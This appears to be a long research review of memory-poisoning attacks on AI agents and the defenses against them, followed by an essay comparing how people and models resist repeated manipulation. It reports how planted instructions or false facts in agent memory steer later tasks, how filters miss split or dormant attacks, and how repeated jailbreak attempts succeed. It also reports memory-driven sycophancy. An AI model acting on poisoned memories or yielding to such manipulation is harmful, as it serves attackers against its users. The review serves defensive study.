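Yang and colleagues measured this effect on five open-source memory systems. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added an attacker's instruction to one item it read during the first task. They then counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In a further test, they used planted text that a stronger model had refined for each memory system.

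| System | What it stores | Planted text saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Several levels, one always shown | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

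With A-MEM, the original text worked in 25% of the sessions in which the agent first read it. It also affected an average of about 1.6 of the roughly 7.6 later tasks in each series, over six times as many as in the first session. These later effects were concentrated in 46% of the runs, which had about 3.5 affected tasks each.

When an agent acted on the planted text, the record of that session could also produce new memory entries that repeated the instruction. With A-MEM and the refined text, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one of these new entries. Deleting only the original entry could therefore leave working copies behind.

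A user may see no sign that an agent's memory has been poisoned. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted rules meant to change one decision in a routine job, such as who should receive a reimbursement. They then removed the planted document and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules from outside documents changed between 59% and 76% of the later decisions. In 56% of cases on average, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and behaved normally throughout.

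These rates measure how much damage a rule can do once it is in memory, but not how often an agent saves a rule from a document it happens to read. The setup made saving a rule fairly easy, because the first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention and the testers could follow up once if it didn't save one.

*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused a malicious instruction but left it in their memory files, where a weaker model or an agent in a later session could still follow it. Some agents responded to an attack by deleting the instruction or adding a security rule, but others moved the instruction to a more trusted location.

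### Memory that writes and retrieves readily

Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses that make poisoning possible. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from information or track where a statement came from. Two more are in the prompts: vague rules about what to save and summaries that treat all sources alike.

The remaining five are in the surrounding software. It may save entries and new procedures without checking them, mix all sources in one context, and let outside text affect the timing of summaries. An agent that refines its own procedures can also build on a bad step, because each run that finishes without an error seems to confirm it.

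Researchers tested six classes of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The attacks include plain commands to remember something, false facts, invented records of past successes, and bad steps in saved procedures.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| How memories return | The agent has to search for them | The service loads them at the start of every session |
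| Attacks that got text saved | 34% | 67% |
| Saved texts that influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that did both | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row multiplies the two rates for each class and averages the results. The gap between OpenClaw and HERMES was widest for false facts, which contain no command for a filter to look for. OpenClaw saved 8% of them and HERMES saved 65%. Dash and colleagues conclude that designers make an agent easier to poison when they let it write and retrieve memories freely to help it with long tasks.

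The comparison involves only two agents, and it measures the exposure but not the benefit. Yang and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. In one test, they filled each system's memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation and later asked a question about them. A-MEM and Memora answered best, with 77% and 75% correct, but the planted text also affected more of their later tasks than of any other system's, about 5% each. Graphiti answered 70% correctly, and the planted text affected only 1.5% of its tasks. A designer can apparently reduce the risk a good deal with a modest loss of recall.

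Cisco found that poisoned memories could make Anthropic's Claude Code present insecure programming practices as good ones, without any warning. Claude Code included user memories in its system prompt, which gave them much of the authority of its core instructions. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix for that attack path, but asks how many other tools still treat memory as trusted by default. The change gives poisoned entries less authority, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

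### Why a check before saving isn't enough

An obvious defense is to inspect each entry before storing it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this defense on 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. A direct attack uses a single entry that is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's server. A compositional attack spreads a falsehood over several entries that each look plausible. A dormant attack uses an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the user prepares a certain kind of report.

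They ran the cases on ten models and counted how often the final response matched the attacker's aim.

| Defense | Direct | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defenses combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check removed 89% of the successful direct attacks, but only 56% of the compositional ones and 64% of the dormant ones. It evaluates each memory entry without considering the other entries or the situation that would make it harmful. A stateless monitor has the same difficulty with attacks that are split into parts.

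Gao and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing entries from the retrieved set and generating the response again. If Δᵢ is the change in the response when they remove entry i, and Δᵢⱼ is the change when they remove entries i and j together, the interaction between the two is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose a wrong answer occurs only when both entries are present. Removing either entry or both corrects it completely, a change of 1 in each case, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each entry separately caused half of the error, Ω would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Ω averaged about 0.18 for the compositional attacks, which suggests that the entries partly depended on each other.

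This dependence also creates a problem for attackers, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces at once. When Gao and colleagues tested defenses that act before saving, 39% of compositional attacks got past the check, but the agent did not retrieve all their pieces together. When it did, 84% of the attacks succeeded. Giving unreliable sources less weight at retrieval probably worked well against compositional attacks because losing one piece can be enough to break them. It did almost nothing against direct attacks, which need only one entry.

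The combined defenses reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. In daily use, a consistency check would also have to accept real changes. A supplier's new address contradicts the old one even when the message announcing it is genuine, and the text alone may not be enough to tell whether it is.

### MINJA and the effect of legitimate memories

In MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker was an ordinary user of an agent whose memory served many people. The attacker asked carefully worded questions that led the agent to write misleading entries into its memory, and the agent later retrieved them for other users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original results as over 95% success at injecting entries and over 70% success at changing later answers on most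 datasets.

Sunil and colleagues suspected that these figures depended on a nearly empty memory store. In January 2026 they repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, trying to make it return one patient's data when asked about another. They tried 50 versions of the planted text, first with an empty store and then with six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question.

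| Store before the attack | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The legitimate entries helped because they competed with the planted ones for the three places in the model's context. In the last two rows, the attacker also planted four entries instead of two, but that change alone had made little difference. With six legitimate entries and four planted ones, retrieving ten could show the model the whole store, so the entries no longer competed for places.

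Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in real hospitals, where the memory store might hold millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the agent retrieves only the entries closest to the question. If nobody has asked about a patient before, few entries would be as close to a question about that patient as a planted one, however large the store is. The experiment also covered just one pair of patients and compared texts by counting the letters that differ, a crude way to find related memories.

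In later tests, Yang and colleagues added their 48 harmless sessions, about 500 messages in total, to the memory stores. The planted text then affected fewer tasks in every system and none in Letta, but with Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tried a similar attack through ordinary use of an agent whose memory held 20 legitimate entries about company policy. The planted entry was among the retrieved candidates every time and changed 65% of the answers. MINJA's early rates are therefore a poor guide to how the attack would perform in a busy system, but legitimate entries don't reliably dilute it.

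### Trust scores and source labels

Services can also give each entry a trust score and refuse to save or retrieve those that score too low. Sunil and colleagues built a defense that examined each entry's content and the code the agent generated, and gradually reduced its trust in older entries. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the defense rejected all 23 candidate entries, which kept out poisoned ones but also kept the agent from remembering anything.

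With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defense accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them malicious, and gave all 82 the maximum score of 1. The checks at retrieval couldn't correct the mistake because they relied on the same scores. Sunil and colleagues call the result a confidence filter rather than a security filter, since it let through well-phrased attacks that the model rated with high confidence.

Source labels add information that an attacker can't change just by writing more convincingly. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, included them in AM-Sentry, a defense for agents that handle email and calendars. In one version, a language model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on its usefulness u, the reliability of its information r, its type t and how identifiable its origin is, o. The software then calculates

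U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the entry only if the overall usefulness U is above 0.4 and the vulnerability V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. But a plain fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 even if it comes from a complete stranger. A false fact can do as much harm as an instruction, which may help explain why this version still let in at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

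A stricter version used a seven-point checklist and a second model to check whether an attack had misled the first. It cut the share of attacks that entered memory to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B applied the checklist poorly and let in 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that examined each memory again at retrieval. Without a defense, about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behavior. With both checks, the average success rate was below 12% for each of the three stronger models and about 20% for Llama.

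The defense did little harm to ordinary work in a simulated week of emails and meetings. But the attackers didn't know about the defense, and someone who knew the checklist could write text to satisfy it. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

Filters designed for prompt injection are a weak substitute. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested detected 68% of poisoning attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attempts that contained telltale wording but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Defenses that learn from past attacks can also become too cautious. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that one planted attack on such a defense reduced success on related legitimate tasks from 100% to 36%.

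### A defense with a mathematical guarantee

Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) caps how often a few poisoned entries can change an answer. In its simpler part, the service signs each entry the agent saves through the proper route, using a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, it ignores any entry without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this reduced the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero.

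A signature can't stop a user who gets the agent to save something false, because the agent signs that entry like any other. SMSR therefore also uses random samples. It retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the service returns an answer with the most common label.

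If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, the chance that a sample of five leaves it out is

C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 15/20 = 75%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each sample therefore includes the poisoned entry with a probability of 25%. For the attacker to win a majority, at least three of the five samples must include it, which has a probability of

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

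This assumes the worst case, in which the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the poisoned entry is in its input. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. When the attacker planted the entry through ordinary use of the agent, SMSR reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 5%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if more of the 20 entries are poisoned.

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Highest possible attack success | Entries needed for a limit of 10% |
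|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and removing near-duplicates. But a per-user limit depends on linking accounts that belong to the same person, since an attacker with three accounts could plant three entries. The signing key must also stay secret, and no other route to the store may bypass the signature.

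The limit also depends on the service not breaking ties in the attacker's favor. A tie occurs when two samples give the attacker's answer and the other three split two to one between "correct" and "neither". The judge is another weak point, because each of Sharma's test scenarios came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a working service would rarely have. A judge that could reliably recognize malicious answers without those reference answers would make the vote unnecessary.

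SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, although running them in parallel keeps the response time to about twice the usual. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 20 questions per setting, in which case the drop is one question.

The loss could be larger in practice, because random sampling is as likely to leave out a true entry as a false one. If only one of the 20 entries contains the right answer, that entry also has only a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three samples. The method therefore suits knowledge repeated in several entries better than a detail that a user mentioned once. A-MemGuard, an earlier defense that compares answers with and without memory, did about as well in Sharma's test, allowing 3.8% of attacks, but it offers no guarantee.

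### Separate stores, expiry and deletion

Giving each user a separate memory store prevents attacks like MINJA from spreading to other users. It doesn't protect a user whose own agent reads a poisoned email, and it stops the agent from using what it learned with one colleague to help another.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has an assistant called Copilot that saves facts about a repository, meaning one project's code. Copilot uses these facts only in that repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). This limits the damage from a poisoned entry, but it may still affect everyone who works on the project with Copilot's memory turned on.

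Copilot also checks a saved fact against the current code before using it. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent parts of it. The agents consistently noticed the contradictions and replaced the false entries with corrected ones. This is a strong defense where the agent can check the facts, but a false memory that cites real code and misinterprets it would be a harder test. A user's preferences are harder to verify, since no code shows whether someone wants their reports sent to a new address.

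Copilot deletes facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days. GitHub's documentation says the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry. Expiry therefore works best against dormant entries. A poisoned entry that affects only a task the user does every 31 days could be deleted before it takes effect, but so could a useful note about the same task. A poisoned entry that passes validation and affects the agent every week could stay indefinitely. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in Letta, which always keeps one level of memory in the context. In a test with up to 60 sessions and no earlier history, the planted text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after it arrived, while its effect faded in the other four systems.

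Users can also look for bad entries themselves. Copilot's users can view and delete their stored preferences, and a repository's administrators can delete a fact for everyone who works there. But according to the documentation for VS Code, a programming tool that includes Copilot, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only downvotes it, and users must go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently.

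Review works only if people can recognize a false entry, and a plausible company policy or delivery address may not stand out among hundreds of other entries. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from so that the service can isolate those from untrusted sources. If the record also listed which earlier entries an agent used to write each new one, a service deleting a poisoned entry could also find the entries derived from it.

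## Whether remembering manipulation protects people and models

Memory is only part of what protects people from repeated manipulation, and models give in easily only partly because they forget. Giving a model notes on earlier attacks seems sensible partly because people expect someone who fell for a trick last year to be harder to fool this year. Applying that expectation to models assumes that memory accounts for the difference between them and people.

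### A pharmacist who forgets every visit

A language model with no memory across sessions is like a careful pharmacist who forgets each visit from a man seeking a controlled drug without a prescription. She refuses him, but he writes down which parts of his story she doubted and returns as a stranger with a better one. He does this 5,000 times.

He would probably get the drug in the end. Even if she gave in only once in a thousand visits, he would almost certainly succeed if he kept coming back, and his notes would help him succeed sooner. If he then published only the transcript of the last visit, she would look gullible. The story that persuaded her might be quite silly, because he kept what worked rather than what sounded sensible.

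Much of the evidence that models are easy to sway looks like that transcript. A jailbreak that spreads online often follows many failed versions, but readers see only the model's one mistake, not the refusals before it. Nobody can test people this way, because they remember earlier attempts. A real pharmacist would recognize the man by his third visit and call a colleague or the police. Models may therefore seem easier to sway than people partly because attackers can keep trying on a model that doesn't remember their earlier attempts.

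The argument shows only that results from thousands of attempts on a model aren't comparable to the result of one attempt on a person. A model may still resist less well than a person in a single conversation.

The story also changes several things at once. If the pharmacist keeps her memory but the man sends a different accomplice each time and shares his notes with them, her memory for faces doesn't help, just as an account record doesn't help against someone with a new account. Her memory for stories still helps because she can recognize another tale about lost luggage. If instead she forgets and he loses his notes, he can still succeed by luck but can't improve from one attempt to the next.

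Anthropic makes a similar comparison in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. (This is not the constitution behind the classifiers.) Unlike a human professional, Claude often can't check who it is talking to, remember earlier interactions or pause to consult a colleague. Many people also work hard and repeatedly to make it misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments. Anthropic concludes that Claude's good conduct has to be especially robust. The pharmacist would similarly have to refuse on all 5,000 visits, because she can't count on recognizing the man.

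### Where the comparison fails

Some jailbreaks work on the first try, when there is nothing to remember. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender of the thought experiment can reply that an attack that is new to one target has often been tried on others. The attacks in that test, for example, had already succeeded in competitions, as if the man in the story had practiced on the pharmacist's twin. But memory wouldn't help when a user gets forbidden help with the first wording that comes to mind, because that is a weakness in the model itself.

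Another objection is that all copies of a model have the same weights, so a single jailbreak may work in millions of conversations. A story that fools one pharmacist, by contrast, may fail with the next, because pharmacists differ in training and temperament. Shared weights mainly increase the damage one success can do and make a long search for a jailbreak more worthwhile. They don't show that any one copy gives in more easily than a person would.

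People also fall for standard methods. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) merged four databases covering 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scammers over a 20-year period. But the scammers presumably failed with most of the people they wrote to, while a good jailbreak can work nearly every time.

The hardest objection to memory as a defense is that people also yield to long pressure they remember. Police interrogations have produced false confessions from suspects who remembered hours of questioning. If targets gave in mainly because they forgot, remembering should have protected these suspects. The best reply is that long pressure works through exhaustion, fear, affection and money already spent, and that memory carries some of this from one day to the next. A pharmacist who remembered a man's earlier visits might report him after three, or she might come to trust him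 after a year of friendly ones.

This reply defends the thought experiment but implies that forgetting can also protect, as it does against gradual escalation. Resets help attackers most when they learn from each failure, and much less when they need the target to change.

### One conversation each

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same task and pressure. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) did this with investment advice. Seven models and 1,201 American adults advised an investor on one of twelve opportunities, six of which no adviser should have endorsed. The adults came from an online panel. Most scored well on financial literacy, but the experiment didn't recruit professional advisers.

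Before the investor applied sustained pressure, 13% to 14% of the people who saw a fraudulent opportunity endorsed it, while none of the models did. The investor then pushed back, for example by expressing enthusiasm or claiming to have done research. Depending on the type of fraud and the investor's opening message, 16% to 26% of the people who had given a warning reported dropping it, compared with at most 8% for the models. The human figures were lower when a language model judged people's written answers, at 4% to 12% for investors who had been enthusiastic from the start. Some of the gap therefore comes from how Powdthavee measured it.

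After the first pushback, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. Some of the models' resistance may be general caution, since the models endorsed sound investments only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't always give in more easily than an untrained person within one conversation, but it isn't evidence about memory across sessions. Each conversation had only three turns, with sustained pressure in the last two, and the models received the whole conversation each time, including their own warnings. The investor was also an eager client, and nobody searched for wording that would defeat a particular model.

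### What warnings do to people

The assumption that memory protects people is easier to test, because psychologists have studied resistance to persuasion for decades. In the early 1960s, William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to an argument by first encountering a weak version of it. He called this inoculation, comparing it to the way a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

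McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea in 1961 with beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Students who read no attack on these beliefs rated their agreement at about 12.6 on a 15-point scale. Among students who read an attack, agreement averaged 6.6 with no preparation, 7.4 if they had first read arguments supporting the belief, and 10.3 if they had first read arguments against it together with refutations. The refutations thus prevented about 60% of the drop in agreement, while the supporting arguments prevented about 13%.

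A 2010 meta-analysis of many such experiments found that inoculation increased resistance by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no preparation. It worked about as well against new arguments as against those the preparation had covered, which matters for repeated manipulation because an attacker rarely returns with the same words. The protection lasted through short and moderate delays but weakened after two weeks.

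Inoculation gives people counterarguments. A simpler measure is to warn them that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments in which people received such a warning no more than 15 minutes before an appeal that contradicted their views. They measured the effect as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is positive if the warning moved people toward the appeal and negative if it helped them resist.

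| When the experimenters measured attitudes | Effect of the warning (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | +0.37 | 20 |
| After the appeal | −0.38 | 17 |
| After the appeal, on topics that mattered to the person | −0.92 | 6 |
| After the appeal, on topics that mattered less | −0.01 | 6 |
| After the appeal, with a distraction following the warning | +0.20, possibly due to chance | 3 |

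The first row is surprising because people who expected an appeal began to agree with it before they heard it. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people who expect to lose an argument would rather change their minds early than feel gullible later. The shift was largest when the warning described the speaker as an expert, and it mostly disappeared when the experimenters canceled the appeal.

After the appeal, the warning usually helped. If 20% of unwarned people would give in, and resistance follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.38 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 11%. On topics that mattered to people, the share would fall to about 4%. These reductions are useful, but someone who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, would still succeed at least once 69% of the time.

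The last row suggests that warnings help only when people have time afterward to think of objections. People who had to do an unrelated task after the warning resisted no better than those who had received no warning.

These experiments mostly concern opinions, such as whether a university should introduce new exams, and a single appeal soon after the warning. They show that preparation can help people, but not that people who remember being manipulated prepare themselves.

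### People who have already lost money to fraud

Repeat fraud victims provide a more realistic test, because they have already been deceived and criminals have a reason to try again. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance* (Langton, Deliema and colleagues, 2024) examines records from four mail-fraud operations that ran for nearly 20 years. Of the victims, 62% responded to more than one mailing, while the other 38% responded only once, at least to these four operations. Chronic victims, who responded more than 20 times, made up 8.8% of the total and lost an average of $1,771. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) reports that the 10,000 most frequent victims each responded between 82 and 562 times.

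It would be easy to conclude from these figures that the experience teaches people nothing, but they don't prove this.

Suppose that 10% of people fall for half of the scams they receive and that everyone else falls for 1%. Then 5.9% of people would fall for the first scam, and about 85% of these victims would belong to the vulnerable 10%. If the victims learned nothing, 43% of them would fall for the next scam. If the experience halved each victim's risk, 21% would still fall for it, more than three times the rate for the whole population. Earlier victims can therefore be at higher risk than other people even if memory protects them.

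Many victims may also have no useful memory of the fraud. Someone who paid a fake psychic, for example, might never realize it was a scam. Scammers, meanwhile, share lists of past victims and sometimes return to the same person, according to *Love as Bait*, a review of research on online romance scams. A scammer may admit the scam but claim to have fallen in love with the victim. Another may pretend to be someone who can recover the lost money, which works only if the victim remembers losing it.

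Experiments with known victims give a clearer answer because random assignment makes the groups comparable. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment on people who had fallen for telemarketing scams. Elderly volunteers called some of them to warn about a particular type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a fake offer to help get a government grant for a $279 fee, and asked whether they would accept a package with information and an invoice. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* notes that the participants had not consented to being selected, so they had no reason to expect a test.

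People who had received a warning were less likely to accept without hesitation. A warning about the same scam led to more outright refusals, but only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, although it mainly turned ready acceptance into skeptical acceptance. Both the warned and control groups had already fallen for a scam, so the warning must have added something their own experience hadn't.

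In a larger trial, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) measured real payments by working with the US Postal Inspection Service, which intercepts payments on their way to suspected scammers. They randomly assigned 2,253 victims to different groups and tracked whether the victims responded to further mail scams over four months. Repeated mailings about fraud reduced the share who responded by five percentage points. The p-value of 0.029 implies that the true reduction was probably between about 0.5 and 9.5 points.

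*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier abstract, apparently of the same trial. It reports relative reductions in repeat victimization of 8.6% from a single letter and 22.4% from the letter plus five further mailings. Combined with the five-point drop, these figures suggest that about 22% of the control group responded again, compared with 17% of those who received every mailing. The single letter would then have prevented only about two cases per 100 people, which could easily be chance in a trial of this size.

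The control group's experience is particularly relevant to models. These victims got their payments back in the mail with a yellow return-to-sender sticker, which was evidence that something had gone wrong, but no explanation (Langton and DeLiema, 2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*). The other groups learned that they had paid a scammer and how to recognize the next one. That explanation helped, especially when repeated, but most of the people who would have responded again without it still did.

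### What models do with their memories

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding experiment on models, which would give a model an accurate record of one user's earlier manipulation and measure whether it then resists that user better. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra with and without safety context had a similar design, but it concerned people at risk of self-harm or violence. *Bad Memory* reported that some agents responded to an attack by saving a security rule for later, but this doesn't show that such rules make later sessions safer.

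There is more evidence about whether memory makes models agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by adding notes about an imaginary user to the system prompt and then asking a neutral question that should get the same answer for every user. For example, the notes might describe someone who takes pride in predicting the stock market, and the question might be whether anyone can do so reliably.

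The test had 200 such cases, averaging about ten notes each. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how much the notes inappropriately influenced it, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 97%. In a control test of five models without the notes, the rate was about 30%.

The 97% rate comes from cases that Pulipaka and colleagues found with a search program, not from ordinary conversations. The program kept changing the notes and questions to find combinations that made models fail. As with the pharmacist, anyone who sees only the cases that the search kept will think the models are easier to influence than they are. The selection also exaggerates the gap between the two rates, because the search kept cases that went wrong with the notes present. But the cases also caused failures in models that the search hadn't used, so they probably exploit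 a weakness that the models share.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also studies sycophancy in models with memory. But flattering users or agreeing with their opinions is different from giving them forbidden help, and Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test whether memories weaken refusals. An attacker might try to exploit memory by presenting themselves as a toxicologist over several harmless sessions, so that the saved notes could support a dangerous request later.

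These results suggest that a model might give too much weight to notes about manipulation. It might then take a warning seriously, which would help against a real attacker, but it might also treat an innocent person as an attacker because of one mistaken note. The cross-domain results in *PersistBench* support this concern, because remembered facts from unrelated parts of the user's life distorted the response in 53% of cases for the median model. A note about a failed jailbreak could similarly affect the answer to a later question about taxes.

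A direct test would require few resources. Researchers could give the same model the same new attacks under four conditions: no memory, a plain record of the user's earlier attempts, the record with an explanation of the method, and an irrelevant note of similar length. The irrelevant note would show whether any extra text makes the model more cautious. About 435 independent attempts per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. The researchers would also need to put the same notes before harmless requests and count the extra refusals, because a model that refused every request would otherwise appear to have learned the most.

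### A record, a lesson and a change in disposition

The human experiments suggest that "remembering manipulation" can refer to a record of what happened, a lesson in how to recognize or answer similar attempts, or a change in disposition. A change in disposition alters how someone behaves even when they aren't thinking about the record or the lesson.

| | Record | Lesson | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
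| In the pharmacist | "This man asked for the drug on Tuesday" | "Check any story about lost luggage" | She has become more careful with everyone |
| In a model | A note on one user's attempts | A rule that the service adds to every session | Weights that training has changed |
| Effect on an attacker with a new account | None, unless the service links the accounts | Works if the method is similar | Works, at least against methods like those in training |
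| Who suffers from a mistake | Usually one user | Anyone whose request fits the rule | Potentially every user |

The fraud trials tested lessons and found modest benefits that depended on timing and repetition. They provide little support for a bare record, since the victims who got only a returned payment did worse. A developer who saves a list of a user's refused requests may therefore be giving the model something closer to a bare record than to a lesson. The model might be able to work out the lesson from the list, but someone would have to test that.

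Lessons still apply when an attacker opens another account, but they also spread mistakes more widely. Noor and Jiang found that one planted attack on a defense that learned from experience disrupted related legitimate tasks.

An outside monitor instead blocks certain users. The model may have no information about what they did, and its values stay the same. If a blocked user has someone else make the request, or the block list is lost, the model will respond as it did before. Blocking users is often enough, but a fall in successful attacks after a wave of bans is not evidence that the model itself has become harder to manipulate.

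A note that the model reads is an intermediate case. It can change the model's judgment as well as the user's access, because the model can respond to the reason for the warning. But the weights stay the same, and deleting the note restores the earlier behavior. While a rule remains in every session's context, it may affect the next reply just as a value would. The difference matters if the text goes missing, an attacker alters it, or a copy of the model runs elsewhere without it.

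In people, the memory of a deception can turn into a rule of thumb and then into a cautious temperament without any deliberate decision. A model with saved notes is more like a person who forgets each day's events but keeps a diary. She can look up what happened, but the experience hasn't shaped her. If a stranger writes in the diary, as in memory poisoning, she has no memory of her own to check the entry against.

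Current models come closest to the lasting effect of experience through training. Developers can train a new version on attacks that defeated the old one, and the change reaches every session and account. This training still doesn't give the model a memory of any particular attacker, and it can make the model less helpful to harmless users if the model learns to avoid a subject instead of a method. Attackers can also retrain, as Gray Swan did with the stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker.
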